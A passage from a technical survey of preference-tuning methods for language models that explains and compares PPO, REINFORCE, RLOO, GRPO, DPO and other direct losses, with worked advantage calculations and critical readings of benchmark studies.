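That difference complicates claims about AI feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that almost all of the gain from the reinforcement learning step came from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the SFT data. Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the full procedure. Guo and colleagues' results fit this only partly. When the small XS model judged the larger PaLM 2-S's answers, the trained policy still beat its SFT version 77% of the time on helpfulness, even though a weaker judge can't simply be passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

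Results also depend on how the AI feedback is given. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a separate reward model trained on AI preferences. This version won less than 30% of its comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly as the judge. One likely reason is that the reward model had learned from a fixed set of answers but had to score new ones from a changing policy. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Advantage Regression* that an AI judge agrees with people more when it scores answers than when it picks the better of two. Their method uses the scores to weight ordinary SFT on the policy's own answers, and it outperformed online AI feedback in their tests.

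A direct judge is also easy to redirect, whereas a conventional reward model would need new labels and retraining. When Guo and colleagues asked their judge to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short", the policy's average answer fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, but stayed slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

### Why PPO may be more than the task needs

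Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that DPO's supporters gave up on reinforcement learning too early. PPO was hard to use, but nobody had checked whether a simpler algorithm would work. Schulman and colleagues had designed PPO for policies that start from random parameters, where gradient estimates are noisy and one large update can ruin a training run. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent. At each step it puts most of its probability on a few of the tens of thousands of possible tokens, so its updates should be less erratic.

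They tested this by removing parts of PPO. When they trained Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, the reward was higher the closer λ was to 1, the setting that relies least on the critic. The critic's errors evidently did more harm than the noise the critic was supposed to reduce.

Clipping also mattered little. It affected less than 5% of the loss on average because the policy changed slowly from one batch to the next. Turning clipping off, and then removing the probability ratio ρ as well, slightly improved the results.

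Their last objection is that PPO treats each token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and adding a token to a text has a completely predictable result, unlike moving a robot's arm. The whole answer can therefore count as one action with one reward, and there is no need to predict the reward from a partial answer.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert explains that these algorithms share one basic update. They multiply the gradient of an answer's log-probability by a number, called the advantage, that measures how good the answer was. They differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage.

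REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest. Its gradient is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of

( R(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R(x, y) is the reward-model score minus the KL penalty, as in PPO, and b is a baseline. Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers, but a good choice of b makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues used the average of all rewards so far in training as b, which is crude because it is the same for easy and hard prompts.

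RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

This baseline replaces the critic. It leaves out the answer's own reward, so it is independent of the answer and the gradient estimate stays correct on average.

GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, comes from a project at the Chinese company DeepSeek to train a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had two reasons for dropping the critic. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of G answers, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

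A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Every token in answer i gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, and maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ) − β·KL_t ]

The sums run over the answers and their tokens. KL_t estimates the KL divergence at token t. It equals q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. PPO and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward before calculating the advantage, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss.

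Suppose the policy writes four answers and the reward model gives them 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. For RLOO, the best answer's baseline is the average of 0, 1 and 1, or 0.67, and its advantage is 2 − 0.67 = 1.33. The worst answer's advantage is 0 − 1.33 = −1.33, and the middle two get 0. Both methods raise the probability of the best answer, lower that of the worst and ignore the rest. Other groups separate them:

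| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.33, 0, 0, 1.33 |
| 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.13, 0, 0, 0.13 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO produces advantages of the same size whether the rewards in a group have a spread of 0.2 or 2. This keeps the scale of the reward model's scores from affecting training, but it also magnifies small differences that may be only noise. GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, unlike RLOO's, but for groups of four this only makes every advantage a quarter smaller.

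Both algorithms need a policy, a reward model and usually a reference model, and so does online DPO with a reward model.

### What the first results showed

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, using models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those in the dataset:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
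|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but its lead on dialogue is suspiciously large. PPO's answers with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. A policy that answers requests for help in a dozen words has probably gone wrong in training, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour longer answers. RLOO's 10-point lead over PPO on summaries is more believable. Its lead over DPO was 11 points on summaries but only about 2 on dialogue with Llama. Ahmadian and colleagues ran no human evaluation and did not study over-optimisation.

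They also compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several answers and runs SFT on the best one. With only two answers per prompt, RLOO matched or beat RAFT with four. Adding noise to the rewards hurt RAFT much more than RLOO, because one wrong score can change which answer ranks first, and RAFT discards the rest. As in the DPO paper's experiments, the rejected answers contained useful information.

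The evidence for GRPO came from mathematics. Shao and colleagues used it to train a model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. Its most common answer was right more often after training, but it was no more likely to produce at least one correct answer among many samples. The researchers concluded that training had made the model give correct answers more reliably without improving its underlying abilities.

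### Flaws in GRPO and their repairs

GRPO's formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token in the shorter one. Training therefore favours longer answers among wrong ones and shorter answers among correct ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this partly explains why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training. Many people took the longer answers as a sign of deeper thinking. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation. In its experiments, models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. Liu and colleagues also found the same fault, division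 by length, in several popular PPO programs, even though PPO's formula does not include it.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias, towards very easy and very hard prompts. If a share p of the answers to a prompt are correct, the total push towards the correct ones is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to the square root of p(1 − p) with it. A prompt that the policy gets right one time in eight therefore counts 66% as much as one that it gets right half the time, instead of 44%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates, using Llama 3.1 8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, that the division raises the share of the training signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

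Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes the divisions by response length and by standard deviation, which makes it very close to RLOO. It stopped wrong answers from growing longer and kept performance about the same. Gains in accuracy seem modest. In two comparisons in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 76.5% to 77.2% and from 10.3% to 11.0%. The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker than the case against dividing by length, because the extra weight it puts on hard problems might even be useful.

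Groups with equal rewards are a separate problem, which RLOO shares. If every answer in a group is wrong, or every answer is right, all the advantages are zero and the samples provide no learning signal. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 66% chance of failing all of eight attempts, and about a 4% chance of failing all of 64.

DAPO, another 2025 variant, trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer and discards the rest. According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), it also gives every token in the group equal weight and sets separate upper and lower limits for clipping. Discarding groups wastes the computation that produced them. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes drawing fewer samples for easy questions and more for hard ones. More sampling won't help if the policy never finds a correct answer.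 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that outside examples can teach a model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, which is one reason developers still run SFT first.

Equal groups can also do harm when the reward has several parts. *EFRame* (2025) describes a reward that combines correctness with a small bonus for brevity. If all the answers are wrong, only the bonus differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference count as much as a difference in correctness would. Training then reinforces the shortest wrong answer.

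The name GRPO now covers several formulas. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), common software such as Hugging Face's TRL uses DAPO's token weighting as the standard GRPO loss. With only one update per batch, which is how Shao and colleagues trained, ρ is always 1, so clipping has no effect.

### GRPO with preferences

GRPO became known through mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but it does not require a verifiable reward. Shao and colleagues used a trained reward model, although its training labels came from checking answers. They also argued that GRPO suits reward models trained on comparisons. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so a constant for each prompt remains arbitrary. GRPO removes this constant by subtracting the group's average score, much as log Z(x) cancels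 in DPO.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used GRPO to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, a task with no checkable answer. Another copy of Haiku supplied the rewards, guided by written feedback from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

When the reward comes from a preference model, exact ties become rare, so the policy learns something from nearly every group, but dividing by the standard deviation now magnifies small and possibly meaningless differences. The KL penalty also matters more. Liu and colleagues dropped it for mathematics, which saves the memory for a reference model, arguing that a correct answer is correct however far the policy has moved. They accept that the penalty is useful with a reward model, which is accurate only near the answers it was trained on. For the same reason, Shao and colleagues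 tried retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers between rounds, mixing in 10% of the older data. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

If rewards are only 0 or 1, GRPO can look like a way of comparing pairs. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the totals are 3.46 and −3.46. The push towards the correct answers exactly balances the push away from the wrong ones. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt is

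√( p(1 − p) ) · ( average gradient for correct answers − average gradient for wrong answers )

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO works because it contrasts good answers with bad ones, and that accurate estimates of the average reward matter much less. Both kinds of answer come from the same model and prompt, so their gradients share much of their noise, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If that is right, GRPO should work with groups of only two answers. When one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update raises the right answer's log-probability and lowers the wrong one's, as DPO does. Otherwise, both advantages are zero.

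Three models were trained on mathematics with groups of two samples and with groups of 16. The smaller groups used an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time, and reached 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance. With groups of two, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH finished in 2.4 hours and scored 75.2% on MATH-500, compared with 9.3 hours and 75.9% with groups of 16.

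Some losses are larger than the average. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had a 46.8% chance of solving a problem from the difficult AIME 2025 competition at least once in 32 attempts when trained with groups of two, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16. Wu and colleagues prove that small groups find correct answers at least as often for the same total number of samples, provided the policy keeps improving, but their experiments used far fewer samples for the small groups. At a 5% success rate, only 9.5% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 56% of groups of 16.

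Other papers agree on the algebra but disagree about whether it makes GRPO and DPO equivalent. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) calls them equivalent up to positive weights, given binary rewards and no clipping. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) argues that the weights make them different methods. In its example, two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have GRPO advantages that differ by 2 when they are the only answers in the group, but by about 0.9 when two worse answers are added. In DPO, a pair's weight does not depend on the other answers in the batch.

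In groups of two, GRPO turns any two unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0.50 and 0.51. Two-sample GRPO with a preference reward model would therefore use only which answer scored higher, as online DPO does. Wu and colleagues left rewards from such models for future work.

A more lasting difference between DPO and GRPO is that DPO gives less weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards. GRPO's updates weaken only when the policy stops producing bad answers. DPO can also learn from a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO is designed to use recent samples from the policy.

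DPO and GRPO are most similar when DPO generates new pairs and resets its reference model to the current policy. All pairs then start with equal weight, so the first DPO update on a pair points in the same direction as a two-sample GRPO update without the length division. If training continues on the same pairs, the methods diverge because DPO reduces the weight on each pair, while GRPO keeps updating at full strength until clipping stops it.

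## Which method scores higher when the comparison is fair?

Most comparisons of preference-tuning methods come from researchers who are introducing one of them and know best how to tune their own. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and preference data for every method and put equal effort into tuning each one. Since 2024, several groups with no new algorithm to promote have tried to do this. They tuned the methods more evenly than the original papers did, though still not equally well, and some of their results disagree because of differences in tuning.

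### PPO against DPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO models did well on academic benchmarks, while PPO had the reputation of being behind ChatGPT and Claude. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether academic researchers were getting poor results from PPO because they ran it badly. They identified three settings that matter:

- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which keeps the size of the updates steady.
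- **Large batches** use many more answers per update than the 64 in their baseline.
- **A moving reference model** drifts slowly towards the policy, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model.

They added the settings one at a time. The dialogue column of the table shows the average score from a reward model that was not used in training. The other columns show the share of programming problems from the APPS dataset that Code Llama 34B solved in at least one of five attempts.

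| Training | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On dialogue, the three settings made little difference. On code, baseline PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model, but PPO with all three settings scored well above it. An iterative version of DPO scored 34.2% on the introductory problems. DPO would have come out ahead if the comparison had included only baseline PPO.

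With all three settings in place, PPO also beat DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30% and the rest as ties. On a safety dataset, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's were also more helpful. DPO's safety rate was only 55.4% until the researchers ran SFT on safe answers from the dataset and removed the pairs in which both answers had the same safety label.

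The widest gap was on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. But the reward in the code experiments came from running the programs against tests, so these results don't show how well PPO works with a learned reward model. The ordinary DPO run also failed, since the model could solve 15% of the problems before it and wrote meaningless snippets afterwards. This shows that DPO can break on this kind of data, but not how a working DPO run would have compared. PPO's advantage also depended on model size, and with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama it did slightly worse than SFT on APPS.

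Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested the two algorithms on a wider range of abilities. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and used five preference datasets. For each one, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model learned from exactly the same pairs. They then ran 11 benchmarks. This table shows PPO's score minus DPO's:

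| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

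Across all the benchmarks, including tests of factual knowledge, PPO led by 0.7 points on average. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the results for each ability vary a lot between datasets. PPO's advantage in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which made both models much less safe than the SFT model they started from. Nectar, a large synthetic dataset, accounts for most of the gain in reasoning and most of the loss in truthfulness.

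PPO's advantage was most consistent in coding, where it beat DPO with all five datasets. Part of the gap arose because DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score from 45.1 to an average of 43.5, while PPO raised it to an average of 46.4. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics and reasoning problems step by step, which may explain some of their gains on those problems.

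The tie on instruction following also combines opposite results. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the original AlpacaEval, both of which use a model as the judge. The only other benchmark in that category is IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable rules, so PPO must have scored lower than DPO there.

Ivison and colleagues ranked the quality of the preference data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. When they trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the average by only 0.6 points, mostly through better results in school mathematics. They also repeated the DPO–PPO comparison on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, and PPO again scored higher,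 64.9 to 64.1.

### Seventeen algorithms and thousands of runs

Both of those studies compared PPO with only a few alternatives. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The runs used Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on three tasks: Reddit summaries scored by a reward model, the same summaries scored by a fixed rule, and Anthropic's dialogues scored by a reward model. The rule rewarded word overlap with a human summary and penalized length. Each algorithm got the same tuning budget, a search over three values each of the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one setting specific to that algorithm.

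For the two tasks with a reward model, a larger Gemma model compared each algorithm's best policy with the SFT model. These are some of the win rates:

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| SFT on the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
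| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its margin of error is about 6 or 7 points. The differences among the top five on summaries are too small to mean much, but PPO's 17-point deficit to GRPO is large enough to be meaningful. The judge also adds uncertainty, because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at about 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that always wrote the better summary would get a win rate of only about 70%, yet GRPO got 75%. Either these pairs were easier to judge than the ones used to measure accuracy, or the judge's mistakes tended to favour the trained policies.

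The version of DPO that ranked highly collected new preferences during training. Its ranking shows that DPO's loss can compete with reinforcement learning when both use fresh data, but not whether ordinary offline DPO would do as well.

The algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and the best runs mostly used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. That was the lowest rate in the search, so an even lower one might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO placed low because it limits both the size of each update and the distance from the SFT model, which holds the policy back too much. They think a training run can limit just one of the two. But their search for PPO varied only the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature. It left out the batch size and the moving reference model, which had raised PPO's scores on code for Xu and colleagues. PPO may have placed low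 because these settings were not tuned, as in the earlier baseline.

Some policies earned high rewards for useless answers, as in Huang and colleagues' failed PPO runs. These policies did so by repeating the same output. The models were also so small that the ranking may not hold at the sizes developers deploy.

### What separates the direct losses

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, focused on offline direct methods and tuned them much more thoroughly. They compared eight losses, all starting from the same SFT model, and tried at least six values of β with several learning rates for most of them. To make ORPO comparable with the other methods, they moved its SFT term into a separate stage and added a β to the preference term.

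On Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Adding a separate SFT stage raised its score to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%, which undermines the argument for training in one stage. But the SFT stage can be short, since the methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5 to 10% of the usual SFT data.

After tuning, the remaining differences were mostly between pairwise and pointwise methods, a distinction that earlier papers had rarely discussed. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, use pointwise losses, which push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down as separate goals.

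Suppose the chosen answer has a score of 6 and the rejected one a score of 5. With β = 1, the pairwise loss is −log σ(6 − 5) = 0.31. If training lowers both scores by 5.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the gap and the pairwise loss stay the same. ASFT's pointwise loss, −log σ(score of y_w) − log σ(−score of y_l), drops from 5.01 to 0.95. The pointwise loss can therefore fall when both scores shift together, even though the ranking has not improved.

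The table shows each loss's best result on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO, two-stage | Pairwise | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 30.8% |
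| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 30.8% |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both tests, and also on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B. The differences among the pairwise losses are small, and their order changes from test to test. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, SimPO led DPO by a wide margin and IPO trailed it. Here, SimPO's lead was less than a point, and IPO scored slightly higher than DPO.

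The gap between the two groups did not appear in every test. With Llama 3.2 3B, all eight losses scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and on Reddit summaries all but ASFT won more than 90% of their comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's limited capacity. They argue that pointwise losses use some of it to shift all the scores for a prompt, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank. By this account, the gap shrinks on very easy tasks because the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones because neither type of loss can rank the difficult pairs.

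They reproduced this pattern with tiny networks on artificial data. The gap was clearest in networks of intermediate size and disappeared in larger ones. The idea is plausible, but without an independent measure of how hard a task is for a given model, it can explain almost any result. They also left out KTO, which learns from single answers, so the result may not apply to it.

The best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, depending on the model and task, and the best β for SimPO ranged from 0.5 to 20. These ranges don't overlap, so a study that uses the same β for both losses puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

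### A controlled study that used one β for every loss

Li (2026) ran into this problem in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. The study included about 240 training runs in a single software framework, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The main test was also GSM8K.

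In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 direct losses, including DPO, using five random seeds per loss. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. ORPO did best, at 53.9%, and SimPO worst, at 38.2%. With 19 comparisons, about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19. By this standard, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

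The test was too weak to show that the losses are equally good. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant, and given the variation between seeds, it would have needed a lead of roughly 6. The test would almost certainly have missed a loss that was truly 3 points better than DPO. The five seeds may also not have been separate trials. The software did not pass the seed to the code that shuffles the data, and for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss.

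SimPO's poor result probably has more to do with its settings than with its formula. Li used β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen answer's tokens need to be about 1.65 times as likely as the rejected answer's to reach SimPO's target. Li's settings raise that to e^(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148 times. This extreme target keeps the loss gradient close to its maximum long after the answers are in the right order.

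The study's most striking claim, that the ranking reverses as models grow, is also based on SimPO's results. The strict scores in this table count only answers in the expected format, while the flexible score also counts answers in other formats.

| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO variant | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
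| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

By the strict score, SimPO ranks last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. By the flexible score, it ranks fourth of the five methods at 7 billion, 4 points behind DPO. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, and it seems to account for all of SimPO's lead. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests on a model of the same size from the same family, tuned DPO also beat tuned SimPO on GSM8K, by 83.0% to 78.9%.

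Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models differently from the smaller ones, using only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters limit how much a model can change, which might help a loss like SimPO that has no reference model. Li tested this by training the 3-billion-parameter model with and without adapters and found little difference, but that model is a poor control for two reasons. Before preference tuning, it solved 62.9% of the problems by the flexible score and only 10.7% by the strict one, so the strict score mainly measured format. Training also lowered its flexible score to between 40% and 45%. Li didn't have the hardware for full training at 7 billion parameters, so the adapters remain a possible cause.

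The study provides very little evidence about instruction following because it included no open-ended requests, human preferences or judge of quality. Strict scoring rewards using the expected format, which is a narrow kind of instruction following, but that format is the same for every problem. Li's results on other tests make it risky to generalise even within mathematics. The five 1.5-billion-parameter models (the GRPO variant, SFT, KTO, DPO and SimPO) were 19 points apart on GSM8K but only half a point apart on MATH, a harder benchmark.

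### Performance and diversity in a new domain

A policy often has to answer requests unlike those in its preference data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on one domain and tested them on another. The domain pairs were Reddit posts and news articles for summarisation, engineering and cooking for question answering, and cybercrime and violence for safety.

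Summarisation showed the largest differences. These are win rates against human-written summaries for Llama, with both SFT and preference tuning on Reddit data only:

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

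Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the domain they train on, while GRPO avoids this. But the gap between Reddit and news scores is a misleading measure. DPO, GRPO and PPO did about equally well on news articles, and DPO's gap is larger only because it did so much better on Reddit. PPO's negative gap is a bad sign, since its Reddit score fell 15 points below the SFT model's, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training. The pattern also did not hold for OLMo, where DPO's gap was about 1 point and GRPO's about 8.

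The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of method. The researchers made synthetic preference pairs for the news articles, with a stronger model's summary as the chosen answer and the original human summary as the rejected one. Training Llama on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5% for DPO, 83.0% for KTO and 80.2% for GRPO. But plain SFT on the stronger model's summaries did at least as well, at 83.4%, so most of the improvement came from imitating those summaries. A tenth of the synthetic data gave nearly the same results.

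The gain came with a loss of variety. For 500 prompts, the researchers generated 16 summaries each and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where zero is no difference. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46, and DPO on the same data scored 0.24. With the synthetic pairs, the offline methods fell to between 0.07 and 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25. Summaries of unrelated articles began to share a template that opened with "The article discusses". The judge did not penalise this, so the win rate alone would not have shown it.

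No method was consistently best on the other two tasks. Question-answering scores changed little between domains for any method. In the safety task, among methods that didn't use synthetic data, KTO without a prior SFT stage worked best for OLMo, with 76.5% safe answers in the new domain against 58.1% for DPO. DPO could also undo earlier training. After SFT on synthetic data, 95.6% of OLMo's answers were safe. Adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%, while adding KTO or ORPO kept it above 95%.

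### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The studies agree most clearly that the data matters more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues found this with 14 existing datasets, and Karouzos and colleagues found it with synthetic ones. There is also good evidence that tuned pairwise direct losses perform about equally well on instruction following. That evidence comes mainly from Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches, because Li's comparison was too noisy to rule out moderate differences.

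The studies conflict most over PPO. PPO beat DPO in both studies from 2024, but it did worse than online DPO in Spangher and colleagues' tests, and worse than its own SFT model on Reddit summaries in Karouzos and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues' baseline shows how easily poor settings can produce results like the last two. But bad tuning is not a reason to dismiss every bad PPO result, because an algorithm that fails for several competent teams has a real disadvantage, even if its best runs are excellent.

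GRPO's ranking is just as unclear. On Reddit summaries, it scored higher than DPO in one study (75% to 69%) and much lower in another (63% to 90%). The studies used different models and judges. The first compared each method's summaries with those of an SFT model, and the second compared them with human-written ones. The first also trained DPO on new answers, while the second used a fixed dataset.

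That last difference is present in most of these comparisons. When PPO beats offline DPO, the final scores don't show whether the cause is its separate reward model, its different update rule or its supply of newly generated answers. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, PPO's lead over DPO shrank from 12 points to 8 when DPO also trained on newly generated answers, which suggests that they explain some of the lead.

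## Do fresh samples explain the gap?

Online methods train on answers that the policy has just written, and many researchers think this is why they beat offline DPO. If a reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO uses, however, its labels on new answers add no information about what people prefer. Fresh samples can then help only by changing which answers the policy is trained on.

### Probability that goes to unseen answers

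Xu and colleagues use a prompt with three possible answers, D, E and F, to show what can go wrong without fresh samples. The dataset contains only one comparison, in which D beat E, so F never appears in the data.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

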